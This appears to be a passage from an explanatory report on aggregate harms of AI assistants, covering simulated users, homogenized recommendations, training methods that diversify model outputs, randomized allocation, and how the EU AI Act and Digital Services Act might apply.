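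Simulations can exaggerate or understate people's reactions. When Park and colleagues simulated five experiments, the effects were typically 8.2 times too large with demographic profiles and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) found the opposite in simulations of experiments that told people how widely others support climate action. Real participants' beliefs about social norms shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, but the beliefs of participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted by only 0.065.

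Shao and colleagues also re-examined GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect. GPT-4 matched 58 effects, but predicting "no effect" every time would have matched 72, because many of the real effects were small. GPT-4's predictions were still informative, since they matched 16 effects that "no effect" missed, and noise alone would have produced fewer than two such matches. Aggregate harms often involve small effects on each person, so a simulation whose users never react to anything could pass many such tests.

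Simulated people may also be too easily influenced. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), language models changed their beliefs and conformed to others more than the people they imitated did. Simulated people also use assistants differently from real people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared real and simulated players who asked an AI for help with the board game Othello. Both groups usually got the correct move when they asked for a solution, but the simulation did not reproduce what happened when real players thought aloud.

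### How missing variety distorts the result

Suppose ten ideas are equally popular among real people, so the effective number of ideas is 10. Now suppose an assistant always suggests the same idea, and a third of users adopt it regardless of what they would have chosen. That idea's share rises to 40%, the other nine fall to 6.7% each, and the effective number drops to 5.

Now suppose language models simulate the users. Even before seeing the assistant's suggestion, they choose that idea most often, because similar models tend to make similar choices. The suggested idea starts with 55% of users and the other nine ideas have 5% each, so the effective number of ideas is 3.1. If a third of the simulated users adopt the suggestion, whatever their first choice was, its share rises to 70% and the effective number falls to 2.

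| Comparison | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Apparent loss of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in both conditions | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Simulated people in both conditions | 3.1 | 2 | 35% |
| Real people without, simulated people with | 10 | 2 | 80% |

A study that simulates both people who use the assistant and people who don't will underestimate the loss of variety, because the assistant can't remove variety that the simulation lacked from the start. Comparing simulated users with real people who don't use the assistant overestimates the loss, because it counts the simulation's lack of variety as an effect of the assistant.

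Excessive conformity raises the estimate. If 60% of the simulated users adopted the suggestion, the effective number would fall from 3.1 to 1.5, a loss of 52%. That loss is close to the true figure only because two errors happen to cancel.

The bias also depends on how the developer measures variety. In the earlier example, a chatbot moved everyone a tenth of the way towards the same value, and the standard deviation fell from 20 to 18. In a simulated population with 70% of the spread, it would fall from 14 to 12.6. The simulation would show the correct percentage loss (10%) but understate the loss in points (1.4 instead of 2).

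### Making the simulation more useful

Developers can calibrate simulated people to survey data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for simulated results to match real ones. On unseen questions from surveys similar to its training data, the paper's system had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On entirely new questions, the system's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 when given a few examples.

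*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that a simulated population can have the right mix of ages and regions while the answers within each group are still wrong. Simulated users whose opinions match those of real people may also react to advice differently than real people would. An experiment in which real people used an assistant would be a better source for calibration, since it would show how often they adopt a suggestion.

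Using several models can add variety. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), mixing different models changed a population's beliefs more than giving copies of one model different roles. *More Is Not More* (2026) recommends running several simulation designs and merging their output, and found that answers vary less when agents can see each other's. Assigning roles increased the number of distinct opinions by 46% when a single request produced them all, but by only 15% when five agents held a discussion. A more varied simulation isn't necessarily more realistic, because it can include every opinion in the wrong proportions. The comparison with volunteers in 13 languages also suggested that different models share some habits.

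A simulation that gets the size of effects wrong may still rank them correctly. The study by Park and colleagues found inflated effects in simulation, but the simulated and real sizes had a correlation of 0.92, though across only five experiments. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses simulated customers to choose which versions of its customer service agents to test on real ones. Across four released versions, scores in simulation and in real use were highly correlated. The scores measure how well an agent serves individual customers, so the result doesn't show that simulations can rank aggregate harms.

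Simple mathematical models are a useful check on these simulations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which a standard statistical model of how answers vary together did as well as the best simulated respondents. For AI advice, a developer could compare the simulation with a formula in which everyone moves a fixed fraction towards the assistant's view. If the two agree, the formula is preferable because it needs less computation and its assumptions are easier to see. If they disagree, the developer should find out which agent behaviour causes the difference before trusting it. Either approach can also become less accurate over many rounds, because a small error in one round changes what people react to in the next. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) examines this problem.

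### What a developer could claim before release

The strongest claims would be about the assistant's own answers, because the assistant is the real product even when the users are simulated. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method for testing these answers without simulated users. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Auditors then estimate how often the new model misbehaves. A developer could also count recommendations in these replies and forecast, for instance, that the new model will tell 58% of people who ask about housing to rent. Usage analysis after release would show whether the forecast was right. The method can't predict how people will respond to the new answers or what they will ask next.

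A developer simulating people's reactions could responsibly claim that one version of an assistant reduced variety more than another in simulation, but only if the order stayed the same when different models simulated the users and when assumptions about memory, social contacts and willingness to follow advice changed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks of this kind. Such a result would justify a trial with volunteers or a gradual release.

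A developer should not use a simulation to predict the size of an effect unless it has already predicted the results of similar experiments on real people more accurately than a forecast of no effect. A simulation that shows no loss of variety is also weak evidence of safety, because the simulated users may have varied little to begin with.

Anyone who publishes results from a simulation should also name the groups it represents poorly. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a simulation could miss a harm that falls mainly on poorer users. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that developers should not simulate a population without its participation.

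## Giving different users different answers on purpose

If a chatbot sends too many people to the same restaurant, its developer can make it recommend different restaurants to different people. The same idea applies to stories, shopping tips and job interviews. In laboratory tests, developers have made models' answers much more varied, sometimes with little or no loss of quality. But more varied answers don't guarantee more varied behavior, and some questions should get the same answer every time.

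### A thousand visitors and ten restaurants

Suppose 1,000 visitors each ask a chatbot where to eat tonight, and the city has ten equally good restaurants with 100 seats each. If the chatbot always names the same restaurant, 100 people eat there and 900 find it full.

Suppose a chatbot recommends restaurants to 1,000 visitors in a town with ten equally good restaurants that seat 100 people each. If it sends everyone to the same restaurant, 900 people find no seat. If it picks a restaurant at random for each visitor, each restaurant gets 100 visitors on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 (√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9)). The average overflow is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 3.8 people per restaurant, so about 38 people find no seat. If the chatbot keeps count and sends exactly 100 people to each restaurant, everyone eats. A reviewer who reads a single answer has no reason to prefer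 any of the three policies, because each recommendation is equally good.

Now suppose a meal at one restaurant is worth 11 points, a meal at any other is worth 10, and a visitor who finds no seat gets nothing.

| Policy | Average quality of the recommended restaurant | Visitors without a seat | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the best | 11 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Random, with the best twice as likely as each of the others | 10.2 | 89 | 9,200 |
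| Random, all equally likely | 10.1 | 38 | 9,700 |
| Exactly 100 visitors to each | 10.1 | 0 | 10,100 |

Someone who rates the answers one at a time will prefer the first policy, which is by far the worst for the visitors as a group. But if only 50 people ask, they all fit into the best restaurant, and random recommendations reduce their enjoyment by about 8%. Random choice becomes better than "always name the best" once 109 people ask. A developer therefore has to know roughly how many people will act on an answer before deciding whether to vary it. Keeping count works better still, but it requires live information about free seats, and competing chatbots would have to share their counts.

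### Why training favours the typical answer

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection, and its answers at that stage vary widely. Developers then train it on example answers and on people's preferences, which they call post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how variety changed through these steps in an open model, Tulu 3, by asking it to continue poems. The variety score, 100% minus the average similarity of the answers, fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on examples and to 10.8% after training on preferences.

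Part of the cause is the goal of preference training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that if several answers earn the same top reward, a model that always gives one of them scores as well as a model that gives them all. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution is then

New probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

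Suppose the original model recommends ten restaurants equally often, and the reward is 0.2 points higher for one of them. With β = 0.1, the trained model recommends that restaurant 45% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 86% of the time. A large β preserves variety, but it also keeps the model from learning what people prefer.

Zhang and colleagues add a second cause, typicality bias, which means that raters favour familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the old probability. Among answers of equal quality, the formula becomes

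New probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If the original model names a famous restaurant 20% of the time and each of nine equally good ones about 9%, and α is twice β, the famous one's share rises to 56%.

A test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may reflect real quality. Biased preferences also can't be the whole explanation, because the larger drop in Tulu's variety came before preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can make a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

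Recruiting a wider range of raters helps only if the training preserves their disagreements. If 60% of raters prefer Thai food and 40% prefer Italian, a single reward that pools their votes ranks Thai first, and the model may recommend it almost every time. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a model on many possible reward functions, because a short prompt rarely reveals what the user wants. The model can then learn answers that suit different tastes. But if all groups of raters favour familiar text, this method won't remove that bias.

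### A longer list is not enough

The chatbot could also name five restaurants instead of one. This adds variety within an answer, but if everyone gets the same five names, the answers are still perfectly correlated. The five restaurants have 500 seats in total, so at least 500 of the 1,000 visitors won't get a seat, and the number is higher if most people choose the first name. The answers become less correlated only if the chatbot gives different users different answers, or if users consult models that behave differently.

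Tests of variety can fail to show whether different users get different answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models listed 20 answers at a time to questions such as "Name a US state", and the score counted the different correct answers among 100. A model that gave every user the same 20 states would still score much better than one that always said California. To measure variety between users, a tester should compare the single answers that different users would see.

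### Turning up the randomness

The simplest way to vary answers is to raise the sampling temperature. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature T changes each token's probability p to

New p ∝ p^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the model chose a restaurant in a single step, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the sharpening in the example above, where γ was 3. But the same temperature applies to every token, including those in the middle of a restaurant's name, where only one continuation is right.

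*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 14 models. The models ranked some good tokens far down the list, among bad ones, so a higher temperature added nonsense along with variety. Developers can cut off the least likely tokens, but this also removes good options, and the losses compound at each step. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good options at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the good answers can still appear. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better. Even GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city.

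### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead of the model. The prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and a program can then pick one to show the user. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because the most typical response to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

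In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. People also rated pairs of texts for similarity, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per request | Five texts per request | Five texts with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement in variety came from asking for five at once, while for stories it came from asking for probabilities. The basic method lowered quality, though less in larger models. In those models, versions that added reasoning or several rounds of requests improved quality. A language model judged the quality, so these results depend on how that model rates writing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording requests also raised measured variety in metaphors.

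The final choice should come from a random number generator, as with passwords. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites evidence that models can state the right probabilities but don't follow them when they choose. *CogGym* (2026) found a similar gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most experiments, the distribution the model stated was closer to the spread of human answers than the model's own answers over ten runs were.

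### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also reward variety during training. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, has a model write many answers to a prompt and scores their quality. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the good answers to the most ordinary of the poor ones.

When asked for five words that could appear in a story, a model trained with DivPO gave answers that were 74.6% more varied than those of a model trained with a standard method, DPO, but scored 6.4% lower on quality. The gain in variety was smaller when another model turned the word lists into paragraph-long stories. The DivPO stories used 15% more distinct words than the DPO stories, and their quality was 2% lower.

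*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality by the share of other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model answers the restaurant question eight times, naming one restaurant five times and three others once each. Each of the five common answers differs from three of the other seven, so it keeps 3/7 of its reward, while each unusual answer keeps all of it. Because quality and difference are multiplied, an unusual but bad answer earns little.

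The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often a language model chose Llama's answers over those of a fixed reference model.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING improved both measures, so more variety doesn't have to mean lower quality. But a win rate can fail to reflect what a particular user wants. One test prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. A larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which would spread customers among shops, but it added a long justification each time.

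Newer methods refine the reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards variety only in answers above a quality threshold and compares each answer with its closest match, so one eccentric answer can't make a repetitive group look varied. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides an answer's reward by how common similar answers are. The aim is for a model to give answers in proportion to their rewards. In the restaurant example, it would name the 11-point restaurant 10.9% of the time and each of the others 9.9%, close to the even split that seats nearly everyone. The paper tests the method on navigation and image prompts, not advice.

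### Personal assistants and different models

Personalisation gives users different answers for a reason they can recognise. It reduces crowding if tastes differ, but 1,000 tourists with similar profiles may all get the same recommendation. Thejaswi and colleagues predict that personal assistants can preserve differences in writing style, but they tested this only in simulations. Different inputs can even backfire, as when giving simulated investors separate noisy signals made them act more alike.

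Another option is to send questions to different models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many answers as possible to questions from real users, and found that no model was best on every question. They scored each list on quality and variety combined, as a percentage of the best possible score. A router, a program trained to choose a model for each question, scored 26.3%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model and 33.0% for always choosing the best model for each question.

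This router still sends everyone who asks the same question to the same model, so it produces better lists but may not make users' answers less alike. To make answers vary more between users, a provider would have to assign users to models at random. Judging by the earlier comparison of models and volunteers in 13 languages, mixing many models would close about half the gap in variety between one model and a human population. Some users would also get a weaker model.

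A provider could instead vary how one model reasons. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model think in different languages widened the range of cultural knowledge and values in its answers.

### Lotteries for jobs and medicines

Creel and Hellman suggested adding some randomness to hiring so that employers using the same model wouldn't all reject the same people. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, develop the idea for jobs, medicines and other things that more people deserve than can get.

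Jain and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to get none. So everyone with a claim should have some chance, and stronger claims should get better odds. Jain and colleagues add that a model only estimates these claims, so a fixed ranking treats uncertain estimates as certain and can repeat the same mistake everywhere.

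The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair to someone with a much stronger claim. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 99% chance of surviving with it while the other has a 1% chance, a lottery weighted by these chances gives the kidney to the second patient one time in 100.

Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery in response. For example, an employer with 400 applicants for 100 interviews could invite the 50 highest-ranked and draw the other 50 at random from the next 100. In simulations, such lotteries reduced decision-makers' expected success by about 2%. When more than two decision-makers used one, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected fell by over 20%.

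The reply meets Hooker's objection by giving up part of Broome's principle, since the 250 lowest-ranked applicants still have no chance. Another of their lotteries can give some of these people a chance. It identifies the applicants who differ greatly from everyone in the training data. If the ranking would have given places to any of them, the lottery draws for those places among the whole group. Someone with an unusual CV could then get an interview even if the model had ranked her near the bottom.

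Employers would also have to run separate draws. If they all used the same software with the same random seed, the same applicants could lose every draw.

### When everyone should get the same answer

Giving users different answers is a mistake when a question has one right answer, such as "What is the boiling point of water?" In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who test and revise prompts wanted consistency for facts and variety for tasks such as creative writing.

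Safety advice should usually be consistent too. If one way of treating a burn is safest, a chatbot that sometimes suggests the second-best way harms the people who get that answer. An exception is advice that causes crowding. During an evacuation, officials may need to send neighbourhoods along different roads, but they should plan the split rather than leave it to chance.

Equal treatment can also rule out randomness. Two people with the same income and family circumstances should get the same answer about whether they qualify for a benefit, because explaining the rules to one doesn't prevent the other from getting the same explanation. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice for a related reason: a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with other defendants.

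Voting advice is harder to classify. If two parties suit a voter equally well, a chatbot could avoid leaning towards the larger one by choosing at random, but she may not want a coin toss to influence her vote. Showing her both parties in random order would respect her choice better. Randomness alone doesn't remove a lean, since a chatbot that chooses at random for each user separately can still favour one party 51% of the time.

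### From varied answers to varied choices

Varying the advice may not spread people out if many of them follow each other instead. Suppose the chatbot recommends the ten restaurants at random, but half of the 1,000 visitors ignore it and follow a crowd to the most famous one. That restaurant gets about 550 visitors, 450 more than it can seat. Kaggle contestants may have spread the seed 42 similarly, by copying each other's code.

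Users who choose from a varied list may also reduce the variety by making similar choices. If people prefer familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, many may pick the same familiar joke from a list of five. But people who edit a draft heavily may produce varied work even when they all start from the same text.

The tests of verbalized sampling, DivPO and DARLING compared what models wrote but didn't measure what users did with it. In a field experiment, researchers could give some towns a chatbot that varies its restaurant tips and others the ordinary version, then compare how many people each restaurant had to turn away. For writing, they could assign whole schools to either a chatbot that varies its suggestions or the ordinary version, then compare how varied the finished essays are.

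## Societal effects under the EU AI Act

Developers mostly decide whether to count a chatbot's recommendations or vary its answers. They may have less choice in the European Union, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's definition includes harm to society as a whole but ties the risk to advanced capabilities, so lawyers can argue either way about whether it covers aggregate harm. A second EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), fits voting advice better. In August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules.

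### Which models the law covers

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The duties on systemic risk apply only to some of these models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the law's text as of July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

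The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵).

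Because this threshold is based only on training computation, a model just below it could advise 100 million people a day without triggering the presumption. The Commission could still designate such a model because of its impact.

Developers of qualifying models must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The duty to assess and mitigate comes from Article 55 and has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

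### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. "Specific to" could mean that only advanced models pose the risk, or merely that the risk depends on what makes them advanced.

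The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This impact can come from the models' "reach", or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Because reach is an alternative to the listed harms, wide use may be enough to meet this requirement. Read literally, however, the definition covers harm to society only if it significantly affects the market, a test poorly suited to harms such as election interference.

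The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" matters because much of the evidence on aggregate harm comes from simulations and laboratory tests. A developer can't dismiss a risk just because nobody has measured the damage yet. The phrase "society as a whole" fits aggregate harm well because it refers to a population, so no one person has to suffer serious harm.

Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use those products. If a newspaper, a job site and a bank all build assistants on one model, all three assistants may share that model's slant. The phrase fits less well when chatbots from ten developers happen to recommend the same restaurant, because no single value chain connects them.

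### What the Code of Practice requires

The definition leaves developers to work out what they must do. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a method. The code is voluntary, and following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't prove it conclusively.

A company that signs must identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them and assess the model again. Four risks are compulsory, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

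- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The company must also look for other risks, using a wider list in the code's first appendix. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this list as covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, with examples that include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. The company compiles the risks its model could pose, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. Unless aggregate harm falls under one of the four compulsory risks, it therefore gets a full analysis only if the company thinks of it and judges it to be systemic.

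For each risk it identifies, the company must write scenarios and gather evidence. Some evidence comes from sources other than the model, such as literature reviews, market analyses and records of past incidents. The rest comes from testing the model, modelling and estimating the risk, and monitoring the model after release. For instance, the company could find the Dutch voting test in a literature review and repeat it on its own model.

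Monitoring after release could reveal a lean in a chatbot's recommendations through the private counts described earlier, but incident reports probably would not. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to harm such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A chatbot that gives a million people the same reasonable advice has not malfunctioned, and there may be no specific event to report.

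The chapter applies to models rather than finished products, but signatories accept that they should consider the surrounding software where its effects are reasonably foreseeable. For example, ChatGPT's answers about voting before the US midterms relied heavily on an official source that OpenAI had built into the product, so a test of the model alone could have given different results.

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission expects them to report how they intend to comply.

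### Does aggregate harm count?

The argument that the Act covers these harms starts with the phrases "reach" and "society as a whole" in its definition of systemic risk. A bias repeated across millions of answers fits both phrases, and the definition does not require any single output to be bad. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm and lists "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" among its examples. These harms can build up over many outputs without a single catastrophe.

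The examples show that the law can cover harm that accumulates. But they don't establish that it covers harm caused entirely by individually acceptable answers, because a reviewer could reject a false news story or a discriminatory decision on its own.

The main argument against coverage is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Models from 2023 and early 2024 already wrote uniformly positive book reviews, and navigation apps can crowd a road without using a language model. A developer could argue that if much weaker systems cause the same harm, it isn't specific to advanced ones.

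But that strict reading would also exclude disinformation, because much weaker models can produce it, and the Commission names disinformation as an example. A more plausible reading is that the risk must depend substantially on advanced capabilities. Some aggregate harms could pass this test, since people may rely on a chatbot for voting advice precisely because it can discuss any party's programme. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors in one large comparison, which suggests that capability can make shared mistakes worse. But newer models mostly gave more varied information than older ones, which suggests that capability can reduce narrowness.

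Critics of a broad reading can also point to the compulsory risks, which mostly concern severe events such as an attack with a biological weapon. If every gradual social change counted as a systemic risk, developers would have to assess almost everything their models might influence. The code partly addresses this concern by making the depth of an assessment proportionate to the risk. Under the code, signatories should also settle doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of harm, as well as the Act's definition of systemic risk. A slight loss of variety in birthday poems would therefore need little assessment, much less than a lean in voting advice might need.

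The text can be read to cover aggregate harm but doesn't clearly require developers to look for it. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by publishing guidance with an example of aggregate harm in which every individual answer is acceptable.

### Concentrated voting advice

Suppose a developer finds that its new model, like the chatbots in the Dutch test, recommends the same two parties too often. The model exceeds the compute threshold, millions of people use it, and other companies have built it into their products. Reach and spread along the value chain are easy to establish.

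Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four compulsory risks, but it fits poorly if each recommendation is honest and nobody intended their overall slant. Harm to democratic processes, from the wider list, fits better. The developer would then have to estimate how serious the harm is, and the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

One of the modest scenarios for the Dutch election moved 0.16% of voters. In a two-candidate race, a lean that moved that many from one candidate to the other would change the margin by 0.32 percentage points. If every result between a ten-point defeat and a ten-point victory were equally likely, the lean would change the winner in 1.6% of races (0.32/20). The average effect on the vote is tiny, but the harm in those few races could be great.

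Under the code, the company sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk and must justify them. The company could decide that 1.6% is too high and make the chatbot show all suitable parties in random order, or it could conclude that the estimate is too uncertain to justify a change. The code would require it to explain either decision if it had identified the risk as systemic, but a developer that never put voting advice on its list of risks would not have to explain anything.

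### Similar creative output

Similar stories are harder for the law to cover. Their reach may be just as great, and the plots a model produces most often can spread through every writing tool built on it. But the developer would have to show a foreseeable harm to society, and researchers have shown that AI-assisted stories resemble each other more, but not that readers are worse off. They also found this effect with models that are now far from the most advanced.

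A developer could reasonably conclude that this similarity between plots is not a systemic risk at present. That might change if readers were found to be losing access to whole kinds of stories, or if the similarity spread to political explanations. Repetition is easier to bring under the Act when a model writes code, because the same weakness in thousands of programs could threaten critical services.

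American guidance is more explicit about this kind of risk. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists harmful bias and homogenization among 12 risks of generative AI. NIST is mainly concerned that overly uniform outputs may be wrong, lead to poor decisions or amplify bias. It also warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organizations use the same model. These concerns fit hiring systems that reject the same applicants better than they fit similar short stories, which can be free of both error and bias. American developers are not legally required to follow the profile.

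### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from their services. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't tie systemic risk to advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT became a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

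| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The most advanced general-purpose models | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Usual way to qualify | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations | At least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Harm to elections | An example in the code's wider list | A risk that the company must assess |
| Outside scrutiny | Commission can demand documents and test models | Yearly independent audit, data for approved researchers |

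Voting advice fits the DSA more easily because the law lists negative effects on electoral processes as a risk. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the law also lists negative effects on media pluralism. OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. A search assistant that always cites the same three newspapers might give good answers while other newspapers gradually become less visible to readers. Similarity among AI-written short stories still doesn't clearly fit any of these risks.

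It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the duty covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But the law also covers "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one. If it isn't, the duty would cover a recommendation that ChatGPT makes after searching for party programmes, but nobody would have to assess the same recommendation made in an ordinary chat.

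The DSA could also help outsiders measure a political lean in a chatbot's answers, because approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's remedies work. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for weekly counts of party recommendations, though OpenAI might object that the chat function falls outside the DSA designation.

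### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission described large-scale harm in terms of the four compulsory risks and threats to fundamental rights.

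The office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

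The questions about monitoring could be relevant to aggregate harm, since a developer has to monitor use to notice a slant in its model's answers. However, Mondaq says the questions are meant to protect models and make sure developers monitor use, and it does not mention comparing answers between users. The Commission has not named the companies that received the questions.

Dangerous behaviour by AI agents has drawn a stronger public response. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", although the rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply until December 2027 or, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028.

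In January 2026, the Commission also opened a DSA investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok. A reviewer could have rejected each of those images on its own, so the case gives little indication of how the Commission would treat answers that are individually acceptable but harmful together.

No published risk assessment under the AI Act is known to treat aggregate harm as a separate risk. Developers who follow the code of practice send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission, so a developer could have analysed a lean in its model's outputs without the public learning of it. The closest published work is usage research, such as the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, which judged conversations one at a time.

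OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the DSA's extra duties, and its first risk report is due soon afterwards.
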